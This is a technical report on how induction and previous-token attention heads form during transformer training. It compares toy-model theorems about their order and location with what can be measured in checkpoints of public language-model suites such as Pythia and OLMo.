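# Testing toy-model predictions about attention-head formation against real language-model training runs

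## The attention heads in question and how they were first seen to form

Induction heads are attention heads that let a transformer language model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "Mrs Dursley" occurs on a page and "Mrs" then occurs again, an induction head raises the probability the model assigns to "Dursley" coming next. It usually depends on a previous-token head, which passes information from each position in the text to the one after it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described this pair of heads in very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads form abruptly, in a narrow early window (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). Both groups worked at the AI company Anthropic. Theorists have since used transformers much smaller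 than any in practical use to study why these heads should form and which should come first.

### From tokens to predictions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that did. The loss measures the model's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct token, averaged over many tokens and expressed in nats. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats.

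A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an output from it and adds that output back to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum at each position the residual stream. It consists of the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into scores for the possible next tokens, and the scores into probabilities. An ordinary layer contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Only the attention heads move information from one position to another.

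A head does this with four learned matrices. From the vector at position i, three of them produce a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The head takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at every position up to and including i, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ), where j and m run from 1 to i.

The weight Aᵢⱼ is the head's attention from position i to position j. Most implementations also divide the dot products by a constant. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. The fourth matrix turns this sum into the output, which the head adds to the residual stream at position i. Queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, while values and the output matrix determine what information the head moves. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a head can use the outputs of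 heads in earlier layers but not those of other heads in its own layer.

### The induction circuit on A B C A B

If the pattern in the token sequence A B C A B repeats, the next token is C. Suppose the first layer contains a previous-token head. At each position, this head attends almost entirely to the token just before, whatever the tokens are, and writes that token's identity into a part of the residual stream separate from the part that holds the position's own token.

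| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful (no earlier token) |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" |
| 5 | B | "preceded by A" |

The induction head sits in the second layer. At position 5, it forms its query from the token there, B. It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 3 encodes "preceded by B". That key matches the query, so the head attends to position 3. Position 2 also holds a B, but its key encodes A, so the head attends to it only a little. The value at position 3 comes from the token itself, C, so the head's output raises the score of C as the next token. At position 4, the same head would have matched the A there with the key at position 2 and raised the score of B, again correctly.

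The circuit does not depend on which tokens A, B and C are, so it works even on random tokens. Elhage and colleagues saw the expected attention pattern on a random sequence repeated three times. When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and does almost nothing.

In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how well this simple account fits the heads that form in trained two-layer models without MLPs. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the performance lost by deleting the head this recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens as well as one added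 another 10%. The simple account therefore describes the previous-token head almost completely but misses some of what the induction head does.

A model can also build the circuit another way. Olsson and colleagues report evidence from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, of a head in an earlier layer that attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. A model that relied only on this route would not need to form a previous-token head first, which matters for any prediction about the order in which heads form.

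### Why one ordinary layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at position 3 depends only on the token C and the position number. It contains no information that B came before C, so the query from the second B has nothing to match. Elhage and colleagues showed that single-layer heads instead learn rules about triples, such as making "mind" more likely if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in". Such heads can copy earlier tokens to places where they plausibly fit, but they do not use what followed the current token the last time it appeared.

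Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, formalized this intuition. In their task, the correct output at each position is the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. They proved that a one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of dimension m and p bits of numerical precision can solve the task on inputs of length n only if the product h·m·p grows at least in proportion to n. Two layers can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and precision that grows only as the logarithm of n.

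The proof uses a communication game. Alice holds a string of k bits, Bob holds an index, and Bob must name the bit at that index after a single message from Alice, which is known to require at least k bits. The proof interleaves Alice's bits with markers that Bob places, so that the correct last output of the induction task is the bit Bob wants. Attention in a single layer is a ratio of sums over positions, and the sums over Alice's positions do not depend on where Bob puts his markers. Alice can therefore send her sums, rounded, in a message of about h·m·p bits, and Bob can finish the computation. Since her message must have at least k bits, a single layer that solves the task cannot have h·m·p much smaller than k.

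This bound concerns size and does not rule out large one-layer models. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) likewise notes that bounds of this type do not show that any fixed number of heads is too few regardless of dimension and precision.

### Steps, tokens seen and checkpoints

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of text sequences, computes the loss on them and adjusts the weights once. The batch size is the number of sequences in the batch, and the context size is the length of each in tokens. The number of tokens seen is then

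tokens seen = steps × batch size × context size.

A statement that a head formed "at step 5,000" means little without the batch size and context size, which determine how many tokens each step covers. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on one billion tokens each with many different settings. At a context size of 1,024, one billion tokens take about 61,000 steps with a batch size of 16 and about 1,900 with a batch size of 512.

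Researchers who did not train a model can study its development only through its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular training steps. If a head is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, they can tell only that it formed somewhere in between.

### The abrupt window of 2022

Olsson and colleagues studied small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and a series of full-scale models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They defined an induction head by its behaviour alone. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise the score of the attended token.

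They tracked in-context learning as well as the heads, meaning how much better a model predicts as it has more of the text to go on. They measured it as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A good model has a lower loss later in the text, so the number is negative, though the paper also uses it with the sign reversed. Early in training the gap was under 0.15 nats. It then jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. In terms of probability, the model at first gave the correct token at position 500 at most 1.16 times the probability it gave the correct token at position 50, and after the jump about 1.5 times (taking geometric means). Oddly, the final gap was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The large models gained their advantage within the first few tokens of a text.

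Induction heads formed during the same period of training as the jump, and the loss curve showed a small bump there. Individual predictions shifted as expected. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Later works quote this window differently because Olsson and colleagues give two figures and do not reconcile them. Their main text puts it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps the first 1 to 2% of training for the large models. Their technical description of the small models puts it at approximately 1 to 3 billion, which Aoyama and colleagues repeat. The full-scale runs could not settle the matter because their checkpoints come at steps that double each time, and most of these models have consecutive checkpoints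 at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens. The small runs have a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens. The cautious reading is that the heads formed somewhere between 1 and 5 billion tokens, in runs that shared one company's training setup.

The choice of token range for the window also affects a possible confound from changes in the training settings. In the small runs, the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, and the weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step) fell at about 5 billion. Olsson and colleagues dismiss the drop in weight decay because it came well after the window. That holds for a window of 1 to 3 billion tokens, but a window of 2.5 to 5 billion ends just where the weight decay fell. Still, neither change can be the whole explanation, because one-layer models went through the same schedule without any jump.

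Those one-layer models are the clear exception in the data, since they never formed induction heads and never gained much in-context learning. The theorem of Sanford and colleagues does not explain this result. The models had 12 heads (h), a dimension of 768 (m) and a context of 8,192 tokens. Even at 16 bits of precision (p), the product h·m·p is about 147,000, well above the context length, so the bound (constants aside) does not rule out a solution. The exception is evidence about what training finds in one layer, and it fits the simpler argument that the keys lack the necessary information. One-layer models did show the jump in in-context learning once the researchers let each key mix in the key of the previous token, which further supports that argument.

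It is harder to say how much of the jump is due to induction heads. In the small models without MLPs, deleting these heads removed almost all in-context learning, which is strong evidence. Olsson and colleagues did not delete heads in the full-scale models, and they had only one training run per size, with 14 or 15 checkpoints each. They also raise the possibility that a more general change, such as the model starting to combine heads across layers, produced both the induction heads and the jump.

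*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studied 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and distinguished the loss gap from few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on a different set of heads from induction heads. In models above 345 million parameters, deleting induction heads affected the loss gap more than deleting the other set did. In the smallest models, neither deletion had much more effect than deleting random heads. The loss gap is therefore reasonable supporting evidence of induction heads, but a poor measure of few-shot ability.

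Early formation has also been found in newer models. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three open models with about one billion active parameters and found induction and previous-token heads within the first 0.3 to 2.1% of training in each. OLMoE, one of the three, already had these heads at its earliest public checkpoint, 20 billion tokens into training, so they formed at or before that point.

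None of these observations explains *why* the heads form when they do, so researchers turn to toy models. A typical one, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), has two layers of one head each and no MLPs, and it learns from synthetic pairs of items and labels. Pythia 1B, one of the models in Xu's study, has 16 layers of eight heads, with MLPs, and was trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly human writing. Theorists can work out why a previous-token head and an induction head should appear in a toy model, and in what order. This report tests whether checkpoints from models like Pythia 1B match those predictions.

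## What the toy models predict, and which predictions follow from the proofs

Two mathematical accounts of how the induction circuit forms have its heads appearing in opposite orders, but they are compatible because in each case the researchers chose which weights to train when. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can learn a previous-token head first and an induction head afterwards. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) showed that three training steps can build the circuit with the previous-token head last. Before testing either order on real checkpoints, we should separate what the calculations imply from what the researchers chose in advance.

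Both accounts are about gradients. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, in proportion to the gradient's size, so weights with large gradients change quickly and weights with a gradient of zero do not change. If theorists can calculate the gradients early in training, they can work out which attention pattern will grow fastest.

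### The task and the reduced model

Nichani and colleagues generate each training sequence from a Markov chain, a random process in which each token depends directly on only one earlier token, its parent. A transition matrix π gives the probability π(s′ | s) that token s′ follows a parent s. They draw a new matrix for every sequence, so the model cannot memorise which tokens tend to follow which. Only the location of each token's parent stays the same across sequences. In an ordinary chain, the parent is the previous token, but the theorem also covers other arrangements in which each position has at most one parent, such as a series of separate pairs.

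The last token of each sequence is drawn uniformly at random, and the model must predict the token that comes next. It can do this well by counting which tokens followed earlier copies of the last token. If the last token is A, and earlier in the sequence B followed A twice and C followed it once, the model should give B a probability of about two thirds. An induction circuit can make this estimate if its induction head attends equally to every position that follows an earlier copy of the last token.

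To find out which weights matter, Nichani and colleagues first trained a fuller model on sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 10. It had two layers, one head in each, and no MLPs. Each layer appended its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, which makes the weights easier to read and, as they prove, does not change what such a model can compute. Nearly all the weights stayed small. Three blocks grew: one in layer 1 that matches positions to positions, one in layer 2 that compares the last token with the tokens that layer 1 copied, and one that turns the attended token into a prediction. For the proof they set everything else to zero and fixed the prediction block in its final form. Two trainable matrices remain:

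f(s₁, …, s_T) = Xᵀ softmax( softmax(A₁) X A₂ᵀ x_T )

T is the sequence length, each row of X marks the token at one position, and x_T marks the last token. A₁ contains a score for each pair of positions, with later positions masked out, and its softmax is the attention pattern of layer 1. A₂ contains a score for each pair of tokens in the vocabulary, which determines how strongly the last token attends to positions that carry a given copied token. If A₁ directs all attention to the parent and A₂ is a large multiple of the identity matrix I, the model is an induction circuit.

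Training starts with A₁ at zero, so each position attends equally to itself and to everything before it. A₂ starts at β₀I, with β₀ small and positive. The algorithm trains A₁ alone for a set number of steps, freezes it, and then trains A₂ alone. Nichani and colleagues prove that, with suitable learning rates and long enough sequences, layer 1 learns to put all but about 1/T of its attention on the parent, and the loss comes close to its lowest possible value. The trained model also works on transition matrices quite unlike those in training, as long as no transition is too improbable. This fits the observation that induction heads work on random tokens.

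### Why layer 1 attends to the parent

The key step is a formula for the gradient of A₁. Up to a small error, the first training steps change the scores in row i of A₁ in proportion to

(β₀ / VT) · J gᵢ

where V is the size of the vocabulary, J is the derivative of the softmax, and gᵢ has one entry for each position j that position i can attend to:

gᵢⱼ = E_π [ Σ_{s,s′} (π(s′ | s) / μ_π(s′)) · P(sⱼ = s, sᵢ = s′) ] − 1

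Here μ_π(s′) is the long-run frequency of token s′ in the chain, and E_π is an average over transition matrices. The ratio π(s′ | s) / μ_π(s′) is above 1 if s′ is more likely than usual right after s. So gᵢⱼ is large if the tokens at positions j and i tend to form pairs that would be likely as neighbours in the chain. Multiplying by J subtracts an average, so the scores of positions with above-average g rise and the others fall.

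If j is the parent of i, the probability of seeing s at j and s′ at i is μ_π(s) π(s′ | s). Substituting this into the formula turns gᵢⱼ into the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens, given π. For two variables Y and Z this quantity is

I(Y; Z) = Σ P(y, z)² / (P(y) P(z)) − 1

It is zero if they are independent and increases with the strength of the dependence.

Nichani and colleagues then show that an earlier position j that is not the parent has a smaller g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gᵢⱼ is at most the average of two mutual informations, one between sᵢ and its parent and the other between sᵢ and sⱼ. A token further back can affect position i only through the parent, so by the data-processing inequality it carries less information about sᵢ than the parent does. The average is therefore below the parent's value, so the parent's score grows fastest. The same comparison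 holds at each later step, and the lead widens until nearly all the attention is on the parent. Positions without a parent have g close to zero everywhere, so their attention stays spread out.

### A worked example with two tokens

Take a vocabulary of two tokens and a chain that repeats the current token with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Each token has a long-run frequency of one half, and the formula for the parent, at lag 1, becomes

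g = 2 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) − 1 = 0.64

After two steps the chain is back at the same token with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. At lag 2, therefore,

g = 2 × (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18) − 1 = 0.512

The value at lag k is λᵏ⁺¹, where λ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix. The current token's influence is multiplied by λ at each step. At lag 3, the value is 0.41.

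The parent has the highest value among the earlier positions, as the proof requires. But the layer-1 mask also lets a position attend to itself, and at lag 0 the formula gives λ = 0.8, above the parent's 0.64. If every sequence came from this one chain, the layer-1 head's attention would first shift towards the current token.

The theorem rules this out by assuming what Nichani and colleagues call constant mean. Averaged over all transition matrices, every token must be equally likely to follow every other, so for symmetric two-token chains λ must average to zero. The simplest way to satisfy this is to take half the sequences from the chain above and half from a chain that switches with probability 0.9, for which λ is −0.8.

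| Lag | g if λ = 0.8 | g if λ = −0.8 | g for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 1 (parent) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.512 | −0.512 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

In the mixture, the contributions at lags 0 and 2 cancel, and the parent clearly has the largest value. The value at lag 3 stays at 0.41, so a half-formed head in this toy model would attend more to lag 3 than to lag 2. That pattern is specific to this example, so there is no reason to look for it in a language model.

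Human text violates the constant-mean assumption because some tokens follow others far more often than chance throughout the corpus. The argument that the parent carries more information than tokens further back still makes sense for text, at least roughly. The parent's advantage over the current position is less certain.

### What the algorithm decides in advance

The proof shows where the layer-1 head attends, but it assumes that this head forms before the induction head, since the algorithm keeps A₂ frozen until A₁ has finished training.

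The gradient of A₁ also contains the factor β₀. If β₀ were zero, layer 2 would not use what layer 1 copied, and this gradient would vanish. The model therefore starts with a weak induction head that already matches the right tokens, and the previous-token head grows because the induction head can use its output. A₂ would also have a weak gradient if it were not frozen, because while layer 1 still attends evenly, each position holds an average of the tokens so far, which includes a diluted copy of the parent. If both matrices were trained, the outcome would depend on β₀ and the learning rates, and the theorem does not cover that case.

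Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights of the fuller model together, starting from zero. Across 20 random arrangements of parents, with three tokens and sequences of length 20, the layer-1 head ended with an average of 0.837 of its attention on the parent (standard deviation 0.054). A more standard two-layer transformer with MLPs learned a similar pattern. The prediction about location therefore has some experimental support outside the reduced model. However, the researchers report only the final weights, which provide no evidence about order.

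### Weights as associative memories

Bietti and colleagues used a different toy task, in which the model has to learn general statistics as well as patterns specific to each sequence. They counted how often each of the 65 characters in a small Shakespeare corpus comes after each of the others. These pair frequencies are the global bigrams, and they determine how most characters in the synthetic sequences are chosen. Within a sequence, though, each of a few trigger characters always has the same successor, which changes from one sequence to the next. If Q is a trigger and M its successor, the model can predict M after the second Q only by using what followed the first Q.

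A two-layer transformer predicted these successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and over 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

To follow the learning process, Bietti and colleagues treat each weight matrix as an associative memory, a store of input-output pairs. Suppose u₁, u₂, … are input vectors and v₁, v₂, … are output vectors, and the matrix is

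W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ uᵢᵀ

If the input vectors are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying W by uᵢ gives the sum of the vectors vⱼ associated with uᵢ, weighted by αᵢⱼ. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. With the 128 entries used in most of the experiments, the dot product of two random vectors of length one is typically around 0.09. Bietti and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a simple prediction task, with fixed random vectors for the tokens, produces a matrix of this form.

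They froze the token vectors and several other parts of the transformer at random values, which left three memories to learn for the induction circuit:

- The *first-layer keys* associate each position with the one before it, which makes the layer-1 head a previous-token head.
- The *second-layer keys* associate a token with the copied version of the same token that layer 1 writes at the next position, which is the matching step of the induction head.
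- The *output matrix* associates an attended token with a higher score for that token as the prediction.

Another matrix, in a simplified feed-forward layer, can store the global bigrams. When all these parts were trained together, the model learned the global bigrams quickly and the induction circuit more slowly. Bietti and colleagues observed this order but did not prove it. They suggest that it arises because the current token is a strong, direct clue to its usual successor, while the output of the attention layers is at first mostly noise. The same behaviour appeared in a version with an ordinary MLP, layer normalization and no frozen weights, so it does not seem to depend on the simplifications.

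### Three gradient steps, starting from the output

Their theorem about the circuit itself covers an even simpler case, with one trigger per sequence, equally common tokens, no feed-forward layer, and a loss that counts only the prediction at the trigger's second occurrence. Training takes one gradient step on each of the three matrices in turn.

The output matrix is learned first. Attention is still uniform, so it averages all the tokens in the sequence without regard to their order. The correct successor must be among them because it followed the trigger the first time, while any other token is there only by chance. Over many sequences, the presence of a token M in the context therefore correlates with M being the right answer, and gradient descent stores the association from M to M in the output matrix. The model's predictions remain close to random because attention does not yet distinguish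 the right token from the others in the context.

The second-layer keys are learned next. Now that the output matrix can copy an attended token, attending to the right position would lower the loss. Layer 1 is still averaging, so the trace of the trigger is slightly stronger at the correct successor's position than at a typical position. This difference is enough for the gradient to associate the trigger with its copied version. Predictions still hardly improve, because the second-layer head cannot separate nearby positions well. For example, if the trigger first occurs at position 10, it makes up 1/10 of the average there, 1/11 at position 11 and 1/12 at position 12.

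The last gradient step updates the first-layer keys. The second-layer head now responds to traces of the trigger, so concentrating the trace at the position right after the trigger lowers the loss. The gradient does this by associating each position with the previous one, which forms the previous-token head.

Bietti and colleagues chose this sequence, as Nichani and colleagues chose theirs, but the Bietti formulas give a reason for it. The gradient of the second-layer keys is multiplied by a term from the output matrix, and the gradient of the first-layer keys by a term from the second-layer keys. If all three matrices start at zero, neither set of keys has a gradient until the matrix before it in the sequence has changed. This dependence is derived, but it does not establish the timing in ordinary training, where weights start at small random values, none of these terms is exactly zero,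 and all the matrices change at every step.

In both theories, the gradient of the first layer depends on a second layer that can already match tokens. Nichani and colleagues start their model with a finished output matrix and a weak ability to match tokens, so the previous-token head can start to form immediately. The model of Bietti and colleagues has to learn both before its previous-token head can start to form.

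The two orders should produce different timing in checkpoints. Under Bietti's order, the induction head's *weights* are in place before the previous-token head exists, but its prefix-matching score cannot yet be high because the keys it reads are still blurred averages. The score should rise with little or no delay once the previous-token head forms. Under Nichani's order, there should be a delay because the second layer still has to strengthen its match after the previous-token head is complete. Bietti's account therefore shouldn't be rejected just because previous-token scores rise no later than prefix-matching scores.

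A more direct test would replace a layer-1 head's attention with perfect previous-token attention at an early checkpoint. If the head in the later layer then attended to the right position, its weights would have been ready before the layer-1 head's.

### The freezing experiments

The group got better evidence for Bietti's order by preventing parts of the model from learning. They trained only on the successors of repeated triggers and removed the feed-forward layer, leaving the three matrices of the circuit. In each run they froze one or more of these matrices for the first 300 training steps, then unfroze them.

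Training the keys in either layer achieved nothing while the output matrix was frozen, but the output matrix learned the right associations with both sets of keys still random. This is strong evidence that the output matrix has to be learned first in this toy model.

The evidence for the order in which the two attention layers learn is weaker. The second-layer keys learned more easily with the first-layer keys frozen than the first-layer keys did with the second-layer keys frozen, which agrees with the theorem. But training the two together seemed to help, possibly because improving one layer makes the other more useful. In a model where everything trains at once, the two layers might well develop together.

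The previous-token associations also formed much faster at positions below 64 than at later ones. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the previous-token head only needs to work at a trigger's first occurrence, which usually comes early in the sequence.

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, followed the same three steps in the same order and developed this into a prediction about position encodings, which are how a transformer represents where each token is. With an absolute encoding, each position has its own vector, and the model must learn a separate association for each pair of neighbouring positions. After the gradient step, the strength of the association at position t is proportional to 1/t and to the probability that the trigger first occurred at t − 1. Even if that probability were constant, the association would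 be a hundred times weaker at position 1,000 than at position 10.

A relative encoding represents distances, so all positions share the same association with "one back". The association does not weaken along the sequence, but it does depend on the tokens. Wang and Sato note that a model with their relative encoding fails to activate the induction mechanism on tokens outside the training distribution, while a model with absolute encoding can still attend to the previous token in such cases.

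The predicted decline with position applies more to early training than to finished models. In Nichani and colleagues' formula, which also treats each position separately, the initial gradient likewise shrinks as 1/i for later positions. Yet with enough training steps, their layer-1 head attends to the parent at every position that has one. If the decline exists in language models, it is most likely to appear in the first checkpoints where the previous-token head is visible.

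### Tokens with several parents

In text, the next word usually depends on more than one earlier word. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to chains in which each token has several parents at fixed distances, such as the two tokens before it. The model's first layer has several heads, each of which can copy from a different lag within a fixed window. A feed-forward layer then selects which of the copied tokens to use, and a second attention layer attends to earlier positions where all the selected tokens match those at the current position. A single number, a, sets the strength of the second layer's attention.

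The feed-forward layer selects the set of lags with the highest value of a modified chi-squared mutual information. In the special case where all short sequences of tokens are equally common, the criterion for a set of lags S is

log Ĩ(S) = log I(S) − |S| log V

where I(S) is the ordinary chi-squared information that the tokens at those lags carry about the next one, and |S| is the number of lags. The second term is a penalty for matching on more tokens, since longer matches are rarer and the model has fewer examples to average. If each token has only one parent, the criterion selects that parent, in agreement with Nichani and colleagues. With several parents it may select only some of them.

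The penalty for adding a second lag is severe when the vocabulary is large, because the second lag is worthwhile only if it multiplies the information by more than V. The information must more than double with a vocabulary of two tokens, and must grow more than 50,000-fold with a vocabulary of 50,000. In this special case the information can never exceed V − 1, so no pair of lags can beat a single lag whose information is 1 or more. Taken literally, the criterion predicts that induction heads in language models match on one token only. Scherlis found that induction heads in two-layer models partly match on two preceding tokens, which suggests that the criterion is too strict. The tokens of real text are also far from equally common, so the simplified formula gives at best the direction of the effect.

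Chen and colleagues also impose their training stages. They train the feed-forward layer alone, then the first attention layer, then the second, mainly, they say, to simplify the analysis. They argue that the same order would arise without the stages. In their theorem, the feed-forward layer converges exponentially fast, the first attention layer polynomially and the second only logarithmically, and they report similar results when the whole model trains at once. This is more support for the order of the two attention layers than Nichani and colleagues offer. But each rate comes from a stage in which the earlier parts have finished training and the other weights are fixed, so the argument makes the order plausible without proving it for joint training.

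A more serious limitation is that each first-layer head must begin with a preference for its own lag. Chen and colleagues describe this as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads, but for three heads and a window of three tokens, their condition requires each head to place nearly 99% of its attention on its own lag before training begins. The theorem therefore explains how a model selects among heads that already copy from fixed distances, and how their attention becomes sharper. It explains little about how a previous-token head forms from nothing, and the result of Nichani and colleagues is the better guide to that.

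### Vocabulary size and context length

The two main theories also make opposite assumptions about the relative sizes of the vocabulary V and the sequence length T. Nichani and colleagues assume sequences much longer than the vocabulary, so that each token recurs often enough for the model to estimate what follows it. Bietti and colleagues assume a large vocabulary and sequences of moderate length, so that other tokens seldom recur by chance and obscure the signal. In their calculation for the second-layer keys, the useful signal is of order 1/T and the upper bound on the noise is of order T/V, so the signal is guaranteed to exceed the noise only if V is much larger than T².

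Language models have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens and contexts of a few thousand, which puts them far outside the range of Nichani's theorem. They are closer to the range of Bietti's, because the vocabulary exceeds the context, but for a context of 2,000 tokens T² is 4 million, 80 times the vocabulary. Ignoring constants, Bietti's bound would cover contexts of up to roughly 220 tokens. Bietti and colleagues call the bound crude and note that a finer analysis could improve it.

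The skewed frequencies of real tokens make the comparison less clear. In a context of 2,000 tokens, a comma may occur a hundred times, often enough to estimate what follows it, while most of the vocabulary does not occur at all. Common tokens may be closer to Nichani's setting, and names and rare words closer to Bietti's.

The conditions in the proofs are probably stronger than necessary. Bietti's experiments used a vocabulary of 65 characters and sequences of 256, whereas the theorem requires the vocabulary to be larger than the sequence length, and the freezing results still agreed with the theorem. Nichani's main experiments used sequences only twice as long as the vocabulary. Testing the predictions on language models therefore seems reasonable, but a failed prediction would not refute either theorem, since no real training run satisfies the conditions.

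These results lead to the predictions below about location, order and strength. They do not give the number of tokens a language model needs before its heads appear, which separate empirical laws describe.

| Prediction | Derived or assumed | What to measure in a real run |
|---|---|---|
| An early-layer head comes to attend to the parent, which in a simple chain is the previous token (Nichani and colleagues) | Derived, if the second layer already has a faint match and the constant-mean assumption holds | Average attention at lags 0, 1, 2 and 3 in successive early checkpoints |
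| The previous-token head is complete before the induction head strengthens (Nichani and colleagues) | Assumed: the algorithm freezes layer 2 until layer 1 has finished | Emergence points of both heads, and whether there is a delay between them |
| The output matrix learns first, then the second-layer keys, then the first-layer keys (Bietti and colleagues) | Sequence imposed; the dependence of each gradient on the previous step is derived, and freezing experiments support the order | Whether a later head already finds the right position when it receives perfect previous-token attention at an early checkpoint |
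| The model learns global bigrams before the induction circuit (Bietti and colleagues) | Observed in toy training, not proved | Distance between the model's predictions and the corpus's bigram frequencies, alongside prefix-matching scores |
| Previous-token attention is weaker at later positions with absolute encodings but not with relative ones (Wang and Sato) | Derived for a single gradient step, within Bietti's imposed sequence | Previous-token attention early and late in the context, in young checkpoints of models with each type of encoding |
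| Induction heads match on the most informative small set of earlier tokens (Chen and colleagues) | Derived, if the first-layer heads already copy from fixed lags | Attention after repeats of one, two and three tokens |
| The feed-forward layer settles first, then the copying heads, then the induction head (Chen and colleagues) | Stages imposed; separate growth rates and joint training of the toy support the order | Emergence point of each head, and how long the induction head continues to sharpen after the previous-token head has levelled off |

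## Choosing training runs with checkpoints early and dense enough

Most of the predictions above concern the short stretch of training in which the heads form, so a run can test them only if it has checkpoints from that stretch. Few public models have such checkpoints. Pythia, a suite of language models from the research group EleutherAI, comes closest, but its checkpoints are too far apart to show the order of two events that happen close together. Researchers who need finer detail have to train their own models, and the examples below are all small.

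### Public suites

Pythia models of every size train on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens per step. Each size has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only available family with early enough checkpoints to study how induction heads emerge.

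*PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, so each of these sizes now has ten runs. The new runs have about 7,000 checkpoints in total, or roughly 155 each, which is consistent with the original checkpoint schedule. The other models in the table come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token.

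| Suite | Sizes used in tests | Tokens per step | First checkpoint after training begins | Checkpoints between 0.5 and 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 6.9B | 2,097,152 | 2.1 million tokens (step 1) | 0.54, 1.07, 2.10 and 4.19 billion |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M, ten runs each | as Pythia | as Pythia | as Pythia |
| OLMo 1B | 1B | about 2.1 million | about 2 billion (step 1,000) | about 2.1 and 4.2 billion |
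| OLMoE | 1B active, 7B in total | about 4.2 million | about 20 billion (step 5,000) | none |
| OLMo 2 1B, main release | 1B | about 2.1 million | 21 billion (step 10,000) | none |

OLMoE's checkpoints start so late that they give only a latest possible date for the formation of its induction heads. OLMo 1B is a borderline case, and Xu gives conflicting dates for it. According to one of the paper's tables, one of the three induction heads in the final model had already passed the threshold at the first checkpoint. Elsewhere, Xu says the first head passed that threshold at about 10 billion tokens. If the later date is right, the public checkpoints cover the crossing, but the rise toward the threshold could have begun before the first checkpoint.

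If the first checkpoint tested comes too late, it can hide the order in which abilities appear. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how OLMo 2 models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt, and in what order the parts of this ability appear in training. The first checkpoint they tested was at step 10,000, which is 21 billion tokens for the 1B model and 42 billion for the 7B model. By then, both models could copy a label that had occurred twice. Much later, between 315 and 839 billion tokens, the 1B model began withholding a label when none had repeated, so copying clearly came first. The 7B model could already do both at the first checkpoint tested, so the order in that model is unknown. Gao and Gao also tested six checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, but it performed at chance on their task in all of them. Early checkpoints are useful only if the model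 can show the behaviour being studied, which is one reason to measure attention directly.

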